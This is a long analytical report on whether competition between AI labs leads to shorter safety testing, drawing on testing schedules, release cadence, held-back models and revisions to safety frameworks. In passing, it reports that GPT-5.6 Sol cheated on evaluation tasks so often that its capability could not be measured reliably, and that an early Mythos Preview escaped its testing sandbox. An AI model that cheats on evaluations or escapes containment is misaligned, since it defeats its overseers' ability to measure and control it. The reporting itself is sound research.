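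| Skilled work on scaffolds | 10 | 10 versions | 3 | 3 versions |
| Trial with volunteers | 12 | 100 sessions | 0 | Old result reused |
| Repairs and retests | 8 | 2 rounds | 4 | 1 round |
| Total | 50 | | 10 | |

Testing time falls by 80%, while attempts on the first two lines rise from 3,000 to 70,000. The lab could truthfully say that it had never tested a model so much, but automation accounts for only 17 of the 40 days saved. The other 23 come from cutting back on skilled work, skipping the trial and making one round of repairs instead of two. Automating the first two kinds of work and leaving the rest unchanged would have reduced testing time to 33 days, a fall of 34%.

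The extra attempts add surprisingly little, even to the question sets. Suppose there are k questions and the model attempts each one m times. The variance of its average score, as an estimate of its ability on all questions of that kind, is

A/k + B/(km),

where A measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model and B how much its answers to the same question vary. More attempts reduce only the second term. Say that k = 200, A = 0.10 and B = 0.15. Going from 10 attempts per question to 100 then lowers the standard error from 2.40 percentage points to 2.25. OpenAI made a related point about o3 when it warned that its error margins mostly reflected luck on the chosen problems and could be too narrow when a test had few of them.

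The loss from the shorter scaffold work is much larger. Suppose the model has a dangerous ability that appears only with the right scaffold, and each new version of the scaffold has a 10% chance of revealing it. Testers would have a 65% chance of finding the ability with ten versions (1 − 0.9^10), but only a 27% chance with three. If the standard prompts never bring the ability out, the 20,000 attempts at the question sets will not reveal it either.

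The volunteers' old result has a similar weakness. It shows what people could do with the previous model, and the lab is assuming that the new one is no more helpful. That assumption may be reasonable for a small update but not for a large improvement.

### Telling efficiency from corner-cutting

A count of testing days cannot separate the 17 days from the 23. Four other observations could help.

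| Observation | If testing became more efficient | If the lab cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Tests dropped or waived | The same tests continue, or better ones replace them | Slow and costly tests disappear or stop at older models |
| Version tested | Tests start early, and the lab repeats the important ones on the final version | The slow tests cover only an earlier version |
| Problems found after release | No increase in the kinds that the old tests used to catch | More problems of those kinds |
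| Outside evaluators' time | Little change, because the lab's automation does not speed up their work | A fall along with the lab's own testing time |

The evidence of corner-cutting is strongest for dropped tests, because faster automation doesn't explain a missing test. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models for dangerous uses, which means training them further on specialised material such as virology, to see how much harm a determined person could do with them. Criddle reported that it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of work and that its methods were the best it could do.

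For o3, OpenAI did use extra training to make a version that would not refuse requests. Testing that version shows what the model already knows, but not what it could learn if it were trained on virology. Finding that out requires outside experts and special data, so a lab might skip it to save money even if it had no rival.

A lab can also have a good reason for dropping a test. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as one of its critical risks. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether the company cared only about revenue. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and the company's terms of service could address it.

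The evidence is mixed on whether labs test the version they release. Criddle's sources complained that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", earlier versions that it later improved, and the company replied that these were "basically identical" to what it launched. With o3, OpenAI repeated the automated tests on the launch candidates, but METR's study, which required skilled work, covered earlier checkpoints. Longer access can widen the gap between the tested and released versions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may change a great deal in four weeks of outside testing. Without a final check, evaluators given a month may therefore know the released model less well than evaluators given a week.

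Problems found after release are hard to count fairly, because a lab that keeps looking will find more than a lab that stops. OpenAI, for example, said it would keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release. A useful study would check whether a lab's older, slower tests would have caught the faults discovered after release. It would look for cases like the GPT-4 capabilities that took two months to find.

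The time outside evaluators get may be the most useful of the four, because efficiency in a lab's own testing gives it no reason to reduce outsiders' access. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had done the work in a "relatively short time" with simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores.

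Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Testing this short looks more like corner-cutting than efficiency. Evaluators do reuse their own software, though, which may explain part of the fall in testing time since GPT-4.

Labs have in some cases given testers deeper access, even while giving them less time. METR (2026) tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. It still got no reliable measurement, because the model cheated so often. METR estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A few more weeks of the same tests would not have settled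 how to count the cheating.

### How much the testimony can prove

Testimony is good evidence of the timing of tests. OpenAI confirmed the single week of testing for GPT-4o and the shorter testing schedules of 2025, and a company has little reason to admit to shorter testing if it didn't happen.

Such testimony is much weaker evidence of how widely staff share a view, because sources select themselves. If 500 people know how a lab tests its models, a persistent reporter can find eight who think the tests are reckless, whether 50 or 300 of them think so. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many similar items add no witnesses, because they rest on the same eight people.

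Selection can also keep criticism out of public accounts. The people who spoke about GPT-4o feared retaliation, and other employees with the same complaint may have stayed silent. Outside evaluators depend on the labs for access, so "you have to stay on their good side," as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said this did not change its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked any that rested on confidential information.

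Motives are even harder to establish. A tester sees the deadline but usually has to guess why executives set it. One of Criddle's sources said that OpenAI wanted o3 out faster "because there is more demand for it". Demand would give even a company with no rivals a reason to hurry, since testing delays sales. It could also attract competitors, which would make it a confounder in any link between competition and shorter testing. Mills's sources also spoke of profits. To support the race claim, a witness would have to know that managers shortened a particular test because of what a particular rival had done or was about to do, and none of these accounts contains such a case.

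Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, blamed competition directly. In January 2025 he said that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", and that this pushes all of them to speed up, as Fortune (2025) reported. His remark implies that causation can run both ways, since being less careful can help a lab catch up and close competition can make labs less careful. This is an informed opinion about the industry, and it doesn't establish which effect was present in any particular release.

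The timing of the OpenAI cases fits the race claim only loosely. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its year at the top of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4o was tested for a single week, about three months after a near tie with Anthropic, as the claim would predict. But o3's short tests came only four months after o1 had put OpenAI about six months ahead. That lead may have shrunk by then, or managers may have thought it had. Three releases, each with a different kind of model, are too few to test the claim.

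Nearly all of this testimony concerns OpenAI, with Anthropic a distant second. The evaluators' records also focus on these two companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluation reports made in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic and none on Google's.

Even less is known about testing inside Chinese labs, though recent public signs point to more caution there. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes Tencent, DeepSeek and others commissioning outside tests or adding safeguards as the race speeds up. She attributes this to pressure from Chinese officials and from the debate abroad. If the labs whose staff talk most are also under the most commercial pressure, their accounts will make competition look more harmful to caution than it is across the industry.

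## Release dates: more frequent and smaller releases

Every lab announces its releases, including labs whose staff never talk to reporters, so launch dates cover the industry more evenly than testimony does. They also bear on the simplest alternative to the race claim, which is that labs test each release for less time because each release is smaller. A lab that used to release one large improvement a year might now release it in six pieces, test each piece for a sixth of the time, and be as careful as before.

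This can explain the shorter tests only if labs are releasing more often and each release contains less. The records show that the leading labs do release more often. They also show that OpenAI's releases have become smaller, but Anthropic's hardly have.

### How often the labs release

The table lists the version names that three labs introduced each year, according to their own launch announcements. Each name counts once, in the year when customers could first use a model of any size with that name. The table excludes models that anyone can download, and its last column ends in early December.

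| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o, o1 | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5, 4.1, 5, 5.1, 5.2 | GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1, 2, 2.1 | Claude 3, 3.5 | Claude 3.7, 4, 4.1, 4.5 | Claude 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.5 |
| Google | PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5, 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, 3 | Gemini 3.1, 3.5, 4 |

By this count, OpenAI sped up in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, while Google has barely changed. But the count relies on model names, which are a marketing choice. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model of the same name, which users began calling 3.6, and the table doesn't include it.

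A small newsletter's count, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), starts in early 2023 and includes only flagship models and major new versions. Its headline finding is that Anthropic and OpenAI are accelerating and three other labs aren't. Subtracting the last year's releases from its totals gives a somewhat different picture:

| Lab | Releases per year, Q1 2023 to Q2 2025 | Releases in the year to Q2 2026 | Ratio |
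|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.8 | 6 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Google | 1.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Meta | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

Google sped up the most by this measure. SwiftAlerts treats Google's pace as flat because most of the rise came in a single quarter, the spring of 2026. Google's early average is also low because its first Gemini model did not come out until December 2023. Counting from that date lowers its ratio to about 1.75. The newsletter's rule is also loose, since it excludes "point releases" but counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

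Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, the broadest count, shows the steepest rise, with ten labs making 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Whoever requested the chart had already decided that releases were speeding up, since they asked for "the best plot to show how major releases are happening faster". Of the 223 releases it tracks since 2018, only 27 took the outright lead on benchmarks.

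Epoch AI has used two stricter rules for selecting models in its work on the pace of progress. One includes only models that beat every earlier release, and the other includes the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A study of testing needs to include more than the record-setting models. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model when it came out, but Anthropic still had to decide how long to test it.

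### Faster progress at Anthropic

A lab whose models improve faster has something worth releasing more often, whether or not it has a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and hiring.

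The part of the case that METR could publish relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate is 1.4 when the analysis includes every developer's models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other labs tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

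The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no lasting change of pace. Results from the internal models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump still fits well if progress afterwards runs at 1.63 times the old rate. Some acceleration is well supported, though "twice as fast" could easily be wrong by half. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

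METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Training runs also use less compute than many people assumed, so a lab can repeat them often. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

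All of this could happen without a close rival, though rivalry may be part of why Anthropic started using AI in its research so quickly.

### Whether each release contains less

The average step between releases is the yearly gain in capability divided by the number of releases per year, and both have gone up. If the capability of Anthropic's models grows 1.9 times as fast as before and it releases them 2.1 times as often, its average step has shrunk by only about 10%. SwiftAlerts interprets its chart as showing that Anthropic's release rate roughly tripled, which would make the average step 37% smaller. These figures don't cover exactly the same periods, so both percentages are approximate.

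Individual models show a similar pattern. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives AECI scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for its unnamed successor and 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are gains of 3 and 7 points. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) puts the gain from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in 2026 at about 7 points again.

OpenAI's models now improve by much less from one version to the next. On the same index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, which are gains of 15.5 and 6.5 points. GPT-5.5 is only about 8 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI introduced five version names over that range, an average gain of about 1.6 points each.

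A lab may also describe a release as minor because it builds on the same base model as the last one, but that is a poor guide to the release's size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post from Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, but o1 is 15.5 points more capable. Pretraining loss reflects how badly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems.

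### Testing days per point

Suppose that each year a lab makes n releases, tests each for T days, and raises its best score by r points. It then tests for nT/r days per point gained. A lab can cut its testing per release by 83% without changing this figure, as the first two rows below show.

| | Releases per year | Gain per release (points) | Testing per release (days) | Testing per point (days) |
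|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large release | 1 | 14 | 180 | 12.9 |
| Six small releases | 6 | 2.33 | 30 | 12.9 |
| Six releases, progress twice as fast | 6 | 4.67 | 30 | 6.4 |

In the last row, the lab does as much testing as before, but the testing per point halves because progress has doubled. To get back to 12.9 days per point, the lab would have to test for 360 days a year. A team that examines one model at a time would then have only five days left in the year. If progress sped up any further, it would have to test several models at once or accept less testing per point.

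The same calculation can be applied to a real case. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which scored 6.5 points higher than o1, so they had at most 1.1 days per point. GPT-4's testers had six months. At the same number of days per point, GPT-4 would have had to score about 167 points higher than its predecessor. By Globaia's reading of the data, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen only 52 points since GPT-4, from 122 to 174. METR had 15 days with o3, and even at that rate GPT-4 would have needed a 78-point gain.

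So smaller steps cannot explain the short tests of o3. They may explain much of the shortening of tests between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, when each step was small. But the sum counts only days and leaves out the automated tests OpenAI ran while o3 was still in training.

### How a small step can still need a long test

A gain of 2.33 points is within the index's margin of error. If a lab compared each new model only with the one before, it could truthfully report six times in a row that it had found no clear difference, even though its models had gained 14 points over the year, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

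The remedy is to compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment. If the lab ran a full assessment whenever the total gain since the last one reached 5 points, it would need one about every four months if its models gained 14 points a year, and about every two months if they gained twice that.

A small step can also take a model past a danger threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability appears somewhere in those 14 points and takes testers 60 days to find, about as long as some of GPT-4's took. A single 180-day test would find it, but six 30-day tests would all miss it unless the testers carried their unfinished work over from one model to the next. Small steps do have one advantage, which is that when the tests miss the threshold, the released model is at most 2.33 points past it, and its users may discover the ability before a stronger version comes out.

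Anthropic's warning signs show how hard it is to tell when a gradual change has crossed a line. One sign, Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is AI plausibly doubling the company's overall rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model. METR's figure of 1.9 came within weeks. Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already had.

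METR had the same difficulty with an earlier set of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some tests, such as trials with volunteers, take the same time whatever the size of the gain. Suppose that such tests take 20 of the 180 days and the other 160 days scale with the gain, at 11.4 days per point. A release that gains 2.33 points then needs 20 + 26.7, or about 47 days. A lab that tests it for only 30 days falls short by more than a third, even though its testing time per point is unchanged.

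Finally, equal gains on a general capability index can carry different amounts of danger. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview roughly on the existing trend for general capability, but Anthropic was alarmed by its skill at hacking. Under a testing schedule tied to the general score, the model would have counted as an ordinary step.

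### Cadence as confounder or mediator

If close rivals made labs release more often, then release frequency is a mediator, one of the ways competition affects testing time, but if technical progress was the cause, it is part of the path by which a confounder affects testing time.

Faster technical progress can change measured closeness even if no lab catches up. In April 2026, OpenAI's public lead of 5.8 points equalled five months of progress at 14 points a year. At 28 points a year, the same lead would equal two and a half months. But if only the leader had sped up to 28, its lead would have grown by more than a point each month. METR's evidence covers one company, so it shows that this common cause exists but not which way it moved the gaps between labs.

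As a hypothetical example, suppose that for each month of lead lost, labs make on average half a release more per year, and that each extra release per year shortens every test by 10 days. Suppose each month of lost lead also shortens tests by 2 days directly. A regression that ignores release frequency will then give an estimate of 7 days of testing lost per month of lost lead, while one that holds release frequency constant will give 2.

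| | True effect if competition speeds up releases | True effect if technical progress does |
|---|---|---|
| Competition's effect on testing | 7 days | 2 days |
| Error when the study ignores cadence | None | 5 days too high |
| Error when the study controls for cadence | 5 days too low | None |

The data would be identical in both columns even though the labs released more often for different reasons, so a regression on these variables can't distinguish between those reasons. If both mechanisms operate, the true effect lies between 2 and 7 days, and a careful study would report that range.

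Even this range depends on the assumption that technical progress affects testing time only by changing how often labs release models. Automated testing violates this assumption because better AI also shortens the tests directly. A chief executive who likes to move fast also violates it, because that preference leads to both frequent releases and brief testing.

SwiftAlerts lists more funding, better management and a decision to ship more often as possible reasons for a faster cadence. Release dates alone can't show which explanation is right, because a decision to ship more often could itself be a response to a rival. Researchers could instead compare the total testing a lab does each year, though no lab publishes this figure. The total should fall if a lab gives up care to keep pace, but stay the same if it merely splits a release into smaller ones.

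### Models that labs hold back

Release dates also feed into the measure of closeness itself, because public indexes rank labs by the models that the public can use. Let the two labs' best internal models score A and B, and let their best public models trail those by a and b. The measured lead is

(A − a) − (B − b).

When a leader holds back a better model, a rises and its measured lead shrinks by the same amount, although its actual lead is unchanged. When a follower does this, b rises and it looks further behind. The follower's caution then goes with a larger measured gap, as the race claim predicts, but only because the caution widens the gap.

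Anthropic was in that position in the spring of 2026. Its employees had an early version of Mythos Preview by late February. The company announced the model on 7 April, but judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organisations. Kai Williams, in an article reprinted by Fred Talks (2026), describes how an early version got out of its sandbox, the closed environment where Anthropic was testing it, and emailed an Anthropic researcher to say so.

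OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later with a 5.8-point lead over Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.7. Going by Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points better than that model on AECI. If a point means roughly the same on both indexes, counting Mythos Preview would have cut OpenAI's lead from 5.8 points to 1.3, or from five months to about one. OpenAI may also have had a stronger unreleased model, and counting that would widen the gap again.

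Much of the change came on the day Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release, so the near tie in June doesn't show that Anthropic made up five months in seven weeks. A study would be wrong to treat the change as a technical surprise for OpenAI, because it reflected Anthropic's decision to stop holding back rather than a breakthrough.

Which gap matters depends on how competition is supposed to affect releases. Customers can buy only released models, so the public gap is a fair measure of the pressure on sales. But OpenAI's managers had known about Mythos Preview for two weeks when they released GPT-5.5. If they cared about being first to a capability, they had reason to think they were level with Anthropic or even behind it, even though the public index put them well ahead.

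Hidden gaps of this size are common. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average difference of about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 including the weeks when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable. Five points is more than the leading lab's margin at four of the six releases from 2024 to 2026 that took or extended first place on Epoch AI's index.

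The gap also varies. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. By early December, Lifland put the gap at 6.9 points based on Anthropic's figures, with an internal model at 186.3 and Fable 5.2 at 179.4.

Some of this gap reflects ordinary preparation time rather than caution. Any lab needs some weeks to prepare a product, and the faster its models improve, the more points the gap grows in that time. At the 29 points a year that dprkay takes from METR's trend line, 30 days of ordinary preparation produce a gap of 2.4 points, twice as large as at half the pace. At the same rate, Brinton's 5 points equal about two months. A study that used the gap as a proxy for caution would have to convert it into days first, or it would count faster progress as greater care.

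Adjusting the leads seen in public releases to account for held-back models would require the same information from every lab. METR and Anthropic have published Anthropic's internal scores. OpenAI has released its pretraining losses, but each company measures loss on its own code. The curves can therefore show how fast each lab is improving, but not which one is ahead.

A lab that holds its best model back from customers may also still be racing. It gives up sales, but it can use the model to build the next one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage risk. Brinton goes further and proposes that labs do their research only with models they have released, because the lag before release intensifies the race.

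The share of its computing power that a lab uses for safety would be a better measure of its care than the date it releases a model to customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached any conclusion.

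## Published safety documents and the laws that shape them

Outsiders can't see how a lab divides its computing power, but they can read the promises in its published safety framework. If close competition makes labs less careful, these promises may weaken as rivals catch up. Many have weakened, but laws in Europe and California now shape the same documents, and a company sometimes loosens a promise to match a legal minimum.

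### How the frameworks have changed

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Only seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that bind a company to a practice, however loosely.

For each commitment in an earlier version, Zhu checked whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the next version, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company (as when "may" replaces "will"), what the company discloses or what a test result leads to. Changes such as renumbering a paragraph did not count as material.

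The earlier versions contained 537 commitments. The companies left 231 materially unchanged, strengthened 76, and weakened, removed or moved 230. So 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) were in the weaker direction. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments also count as changes. A third of those new commitments came from a single revision by Meta.

Zhu also recorded a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out these 54 mixed cases lowers the figure from 75% to 70%.

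The count weights every commitment equally, although some matter far more than others. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In the 2024 version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Meta's 2026 revision changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Each of these counts as one change, the same as a longer interval between internal reviews.

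Zhu also checked whether the companies' own accounts of their revisions, such as changelogs and blog posts, mentioned the changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight revisions, the companies did not clearly announce 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). They didn't mention 118 at all and mentioned 134 only vaguely. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its danger thresholds when it dropped the figure "2x" from its definition of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

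Companies seem to mention weakened promises about as often as strengthened ones, but less plainly. They did not clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If vague mentions count as announcements, the unannounced shares fall to 33% and 30%.

The evidence is stronger on the direction of the changes than on how well the companies announced them. Claude models did the first round of coding and every reliability check, and Zhu was the only person who coded the data. Two other Claude models recoded a sample and agreed closely with Zhu on what had changed. On whether the company had announced the change, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that the method's inventor requires for even tentative conclusions. All the coders also used Zhu's definition of a material change, which companies may not share. For example, Anthropic described version 3.1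 of its policy as "two minor updates", but Zhu found five material changes in it.

Zhu does not relate any of the changes to how close the labs were. The data do allow a rough comparison between companies:

| Company | Changes to existing commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Anthropic | 117 | 103 | 88% |
| Naver | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 13 | 9 | 69% |
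| xAI | 66 | 43 | 65% |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 23 | 59% |
| Meta | 24 | 11 | 46% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have traded first place in 2026, weakened the largest shares of their promises, as the race claim would predict. But Google DeepMind, which also competes for first place, weakened a smaller share than Microsoft or the South Korean company Naver, neither of which does. OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote their first frameworks in 2023, before anyone had much experience of applying one. If those early promises were unusually ambitious, the two companies had more room to weaken them, regardless of competition.

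The timing of the revisions doesn't settle whether close competition weakens safety documents either. OpenAI revised its document in April 2025, only months after o1 gave it a large lead. With just twelve revisions by seven companies, a correlation between close competition and weaker documents could easily be chance.

### Disclosure about models already on sale

The Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, perhaps partly because the latest edition, from 2025, added questions and graded xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time.

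The transparency scores also don't match the leads on Epoch AI's index well. They rose between the first edition in 2023 and the second in May 2024, three months after Anthropic and OpenAI were almost exactly level. They fell in the third edition, which came out when Google was about two months ahead. Three editions are too few to support a trend, but they don't show labs publishing less whenever the gap is small.

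A published safety test is useful only if it describes the model that customers are using. Companies can change a model after release by retraining it, altering its hidden instructions or replacing the filters around it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies on whether outsiders could follow such changes, using 29 questions that included whether a company publishes a changelog and whether its safety tests name the exact version tested.

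The average was 44% of the available points. Cohere and OpenAI scored highest, at 63% and 62%, followed by Anthropic at 54% and Google at 49%. Meta came last at 22%. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times.

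In this comparison, the labs competing most closely for first place disclosed more than most others. The simplest version of the race claim predicts the opposite, though these labs are also large and face more attention from regulators. Abraham and Bucknall scored disclosure practices but did not count updates, so their audit can't show whether unannounced changes have become more common.

Unannounced updates also affect the study of release dates, because counts of launches and system cards omit them. A lab under pressure from a rival could therefore speed up its releases without any of the usual proxies showing it.

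### Promises that depend on rivals

Under some frameworks, a lab's precautions now depend on what other labs do. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system that has "High" or "Critical" dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

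Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. Zhu found that its new framework allowed the company to consider marginal risk in release decisions, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The previous version had no such provision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

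Some commitments in the new policy apply only in certain competitive conditions. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under another commitment, Anthropic aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

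The first of these commitments is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. In the model, though, safety falls gradually as the lead shrinks, whereas Anthropic's promise ends at a threshold. The second commitment is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms stay restrained as long as their rivals do. Under that commitment, two labs that were exactly level could both be careful.

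These clauses are more direct evidence of the race mechanism than a correlation between dates, because in them the companies name rivals as a reason for doing less. No witness in the accounts from inside the labs linked a particular cut in testing to a particular rival. But the clauses still leave several things unproven.

The company may never have used the clause. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its safety policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed ahead, had "not yet arisen". A clause shows what managers want to be free to do, but it doesn't show how many days of testing they have cut.

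The clause may also depend on something other than closeness, as OpenAI's does on a rival's safeguards. OpenAI's clause could apply if a lab five months behind released a dangerous model without protection, but not if an equally capable rival released one with strong protection. A study that measured only the capability gap might therefore find no effect even if OpenAI followed the clause exactly.

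A lab could write such a clause without any commercial motive, because restricting a model prevents less harm if attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected rival. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by experts with no sales at stake, similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already free to download.

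Finally, a company's stated reason may not be its main one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the collective problem of acting alone as the company's main justification. But PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time, he mentioned "the rapid advance of AI" as well as competitors "blazing ahead". Rapid technical progress is the same confounder that makes release dates hard to interpret. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it wanted commitments it could realistically meet, which a company with no rivals could want too.

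It is also unclear how close the competition looked to Anthropic when it published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. By the end of that month, its employees had an early version of Mythos Preview, so the company may have expected to move ahead just as it gave up its unconditional promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Clauses like these could become much better evidence if a lab ever invokes one. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would give researchers a date, a named rival and a specific safeguard to examine.

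### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It has three important dates:

- **2 August 2025.** The duties begin for models that reach the market from this date.
- **2 August 2026.** The European Commission can start enforcing them.
- **2 August 2027.** Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply as well.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list.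 The law still applies to companies that don't sign, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to show compliance by other means.

The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A company that follows it must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Every update to the framework must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

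The company must also send the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and gives the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim one. The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

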